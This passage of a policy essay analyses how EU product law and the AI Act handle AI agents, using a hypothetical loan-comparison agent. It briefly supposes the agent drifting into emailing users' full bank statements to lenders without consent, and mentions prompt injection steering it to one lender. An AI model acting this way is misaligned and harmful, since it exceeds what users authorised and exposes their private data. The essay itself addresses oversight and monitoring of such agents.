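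The hardest case is when an agent's behaviour changes without anyone modifying it. Suppose the firm lets the agent email lenders to request quotes. The agent keeps a record of which emails worked, and after some months it starts attaching users' full bank statements because lenders then reply faster. Each tool works as the firm intended, but nobody assessed this combination, and 40 lenders now hold private information that users never agreed to send.

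The number of possible tool combinations grows quickly as an agent gains tools. An agent with five tools can use them in 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 different sequences of up to four steps. A sixth tool raises the number to 1,554. About half of the possible sequences then include a tool that was not in the original assessment, even though the firm may think of it as a small addition.

The agent also depends on systems that other companies control. If the AI company updates its model and the share of wrong repayment figures rises from 1% to 3%, the number of users who get wrong figures rises from 200 to 600 a year, although the firm has changed nothing. If a lender starts quoting monthly instead of yearly interest, a loan at 1% a month may look like the cheapest on the market. A web page could also contain a prompt injection that makes the agent steer users to one lender. Some agents consist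 of several smaller agents, each with its own model, and Schnurr notes that their interaction can produce behaviour that none of the models shows alone.

Nannini and colleagues argue that EU product law was not designed for gradual change. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a software update creates a new product if it changes the product's functions in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and the company then makes the changed product available. This test works for an update released on a particular day, but an agent whose behavior changes slowly has no release date for the change, and the company does not make it available again. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification fits such agents slightly better because it does not require the product to be made available again, but applying it still depends on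 someone being able to tell when a change has happened.

They recommend that the provider first list all the agent's actions, data and connected systems, and the people it affects. The provider should then save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original test results, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose changes nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

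This conclusion is persuasive, because a provider must be able to detect a change to know whether its assessment still holds. But the paper overstates the immediate effect by describing the requirements as already binding. The duties for listed uses start in December 2027, so the loan firm still has a year to build its snapshots and monitoring. Even then, the firm may lack good tests, since the paper also finds almost no validated methods for evaluating how systems of several agents behave.

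### How product law already handles open-ended products

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, just as a screwdriver's maker has to expect that people will also use it to open paint tins. A loan firm, for example, can foresee that some users will ask its agent how to hide a gambling debt from a lender, even though its instructions forbid this. The firm needs to foresee the kinds of harm such questions could lead to, not every question.

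A provider can also restrict what an open-ended product can do. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits outside the model, because a model may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files". If the provider gives the agent no tool for attaching files, the agent cannot email bank statements, whatever it has learned. The provider can also require the user's confirmation before the agent submits an application, since checking afterwards is too late if the action cannot be undone. These limits make the loan agent much more like an ordinary product with a known set of functions, but they also reduce its convenience, which is the main reason people use agents.

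Machinery law offers a precedent for regulating unfinished products. A manufacturer can sell a robot arm without a gripper or a set task as partly completed machinery. It supplies assembly instructions and declares which safety requirements the arm meets, and the company that builds the final machine assesses the whole. Article 25(4) of the AI Act similarly divides the work between model developers and system providers. But nobody can specify what a language model will do as completely as a manufacturer can specify a robot arm, whose maximum speed and load need to be measured only once.

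These tools work fairly well for the loan agent, because the firm chose the agent's purpose and can restrict its actions. They work less well for a general assistant that can use any website and any program on its owner's computer.

They also do little about the version of the agent that only compares loans. That version is not high-risk, so Article 9 does not apply to it. Nannini and colleagues think the EU's General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover stand-alone software either, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers security, not bad advice. Consumer credit law may regulate the advice, but no product safety law requires the firm to check before launch that its agent will not lead 20,000 people into loans they cannot afford.

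### Separate rules for general-purpose models

The EU added a chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the Act. According to the European Parliament, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Kaminski and Selbst regard the later provisions as a departure from the product-safety framework.

Article 53 requires model developers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Their developers must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep them secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission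 can designate others, based partly on how independently they act and which tools they can use.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, much of it about how the developer organises its work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the code's commitments, under which a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the developer must promote a healthy risk culture. Toymakers have no comparable duty, and the closest equivalent in the AI Act is the quality management system in Article 17.

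| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | Intended purpose, or the product the AI is part of | Generality, with more duties for the most capable models |
| Detailed methods | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
| Effect of following them | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission has cited the standard | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption |
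| Conformity assessment and CE mark | Yes | No |
| Supervisor | Mostly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

Like product-safety law, the rules for general-purpose models require technical documentation, risk assessment and incident reports, and set general duties whose details are written elsewhere. But they do not rely on an intended purpose, so they do not require an assessment of whether the model is safe for a particular use. This makes sense, since a regulator cannot judge whether a model is safe enough without knowing what it will be used for. The best available substitute is to assess how capable the model is and how carefully its developer looks for dangers, though a developer with excellent procedures can still release a harmful model.

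The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. According to the 2026 amending regulation, codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The European Union therefore removed the Commission's power to approve them through a binding act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. A harmonised standard for models would create that presumption, but the Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems.

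The AI company's compliance with the code is useful background for the loan firm but does not replace any of the firm's own duties. A national authority supervises the firm's agent, while the AI Office supervises the AI company's model. The AI Office would supervise both if the same company or group had developed them. If a model update triples the number of wrong repayment figures, the national authority can examine the firm's tests and the AI Office can examine the update, and they will have to combine their findings to explain the error.
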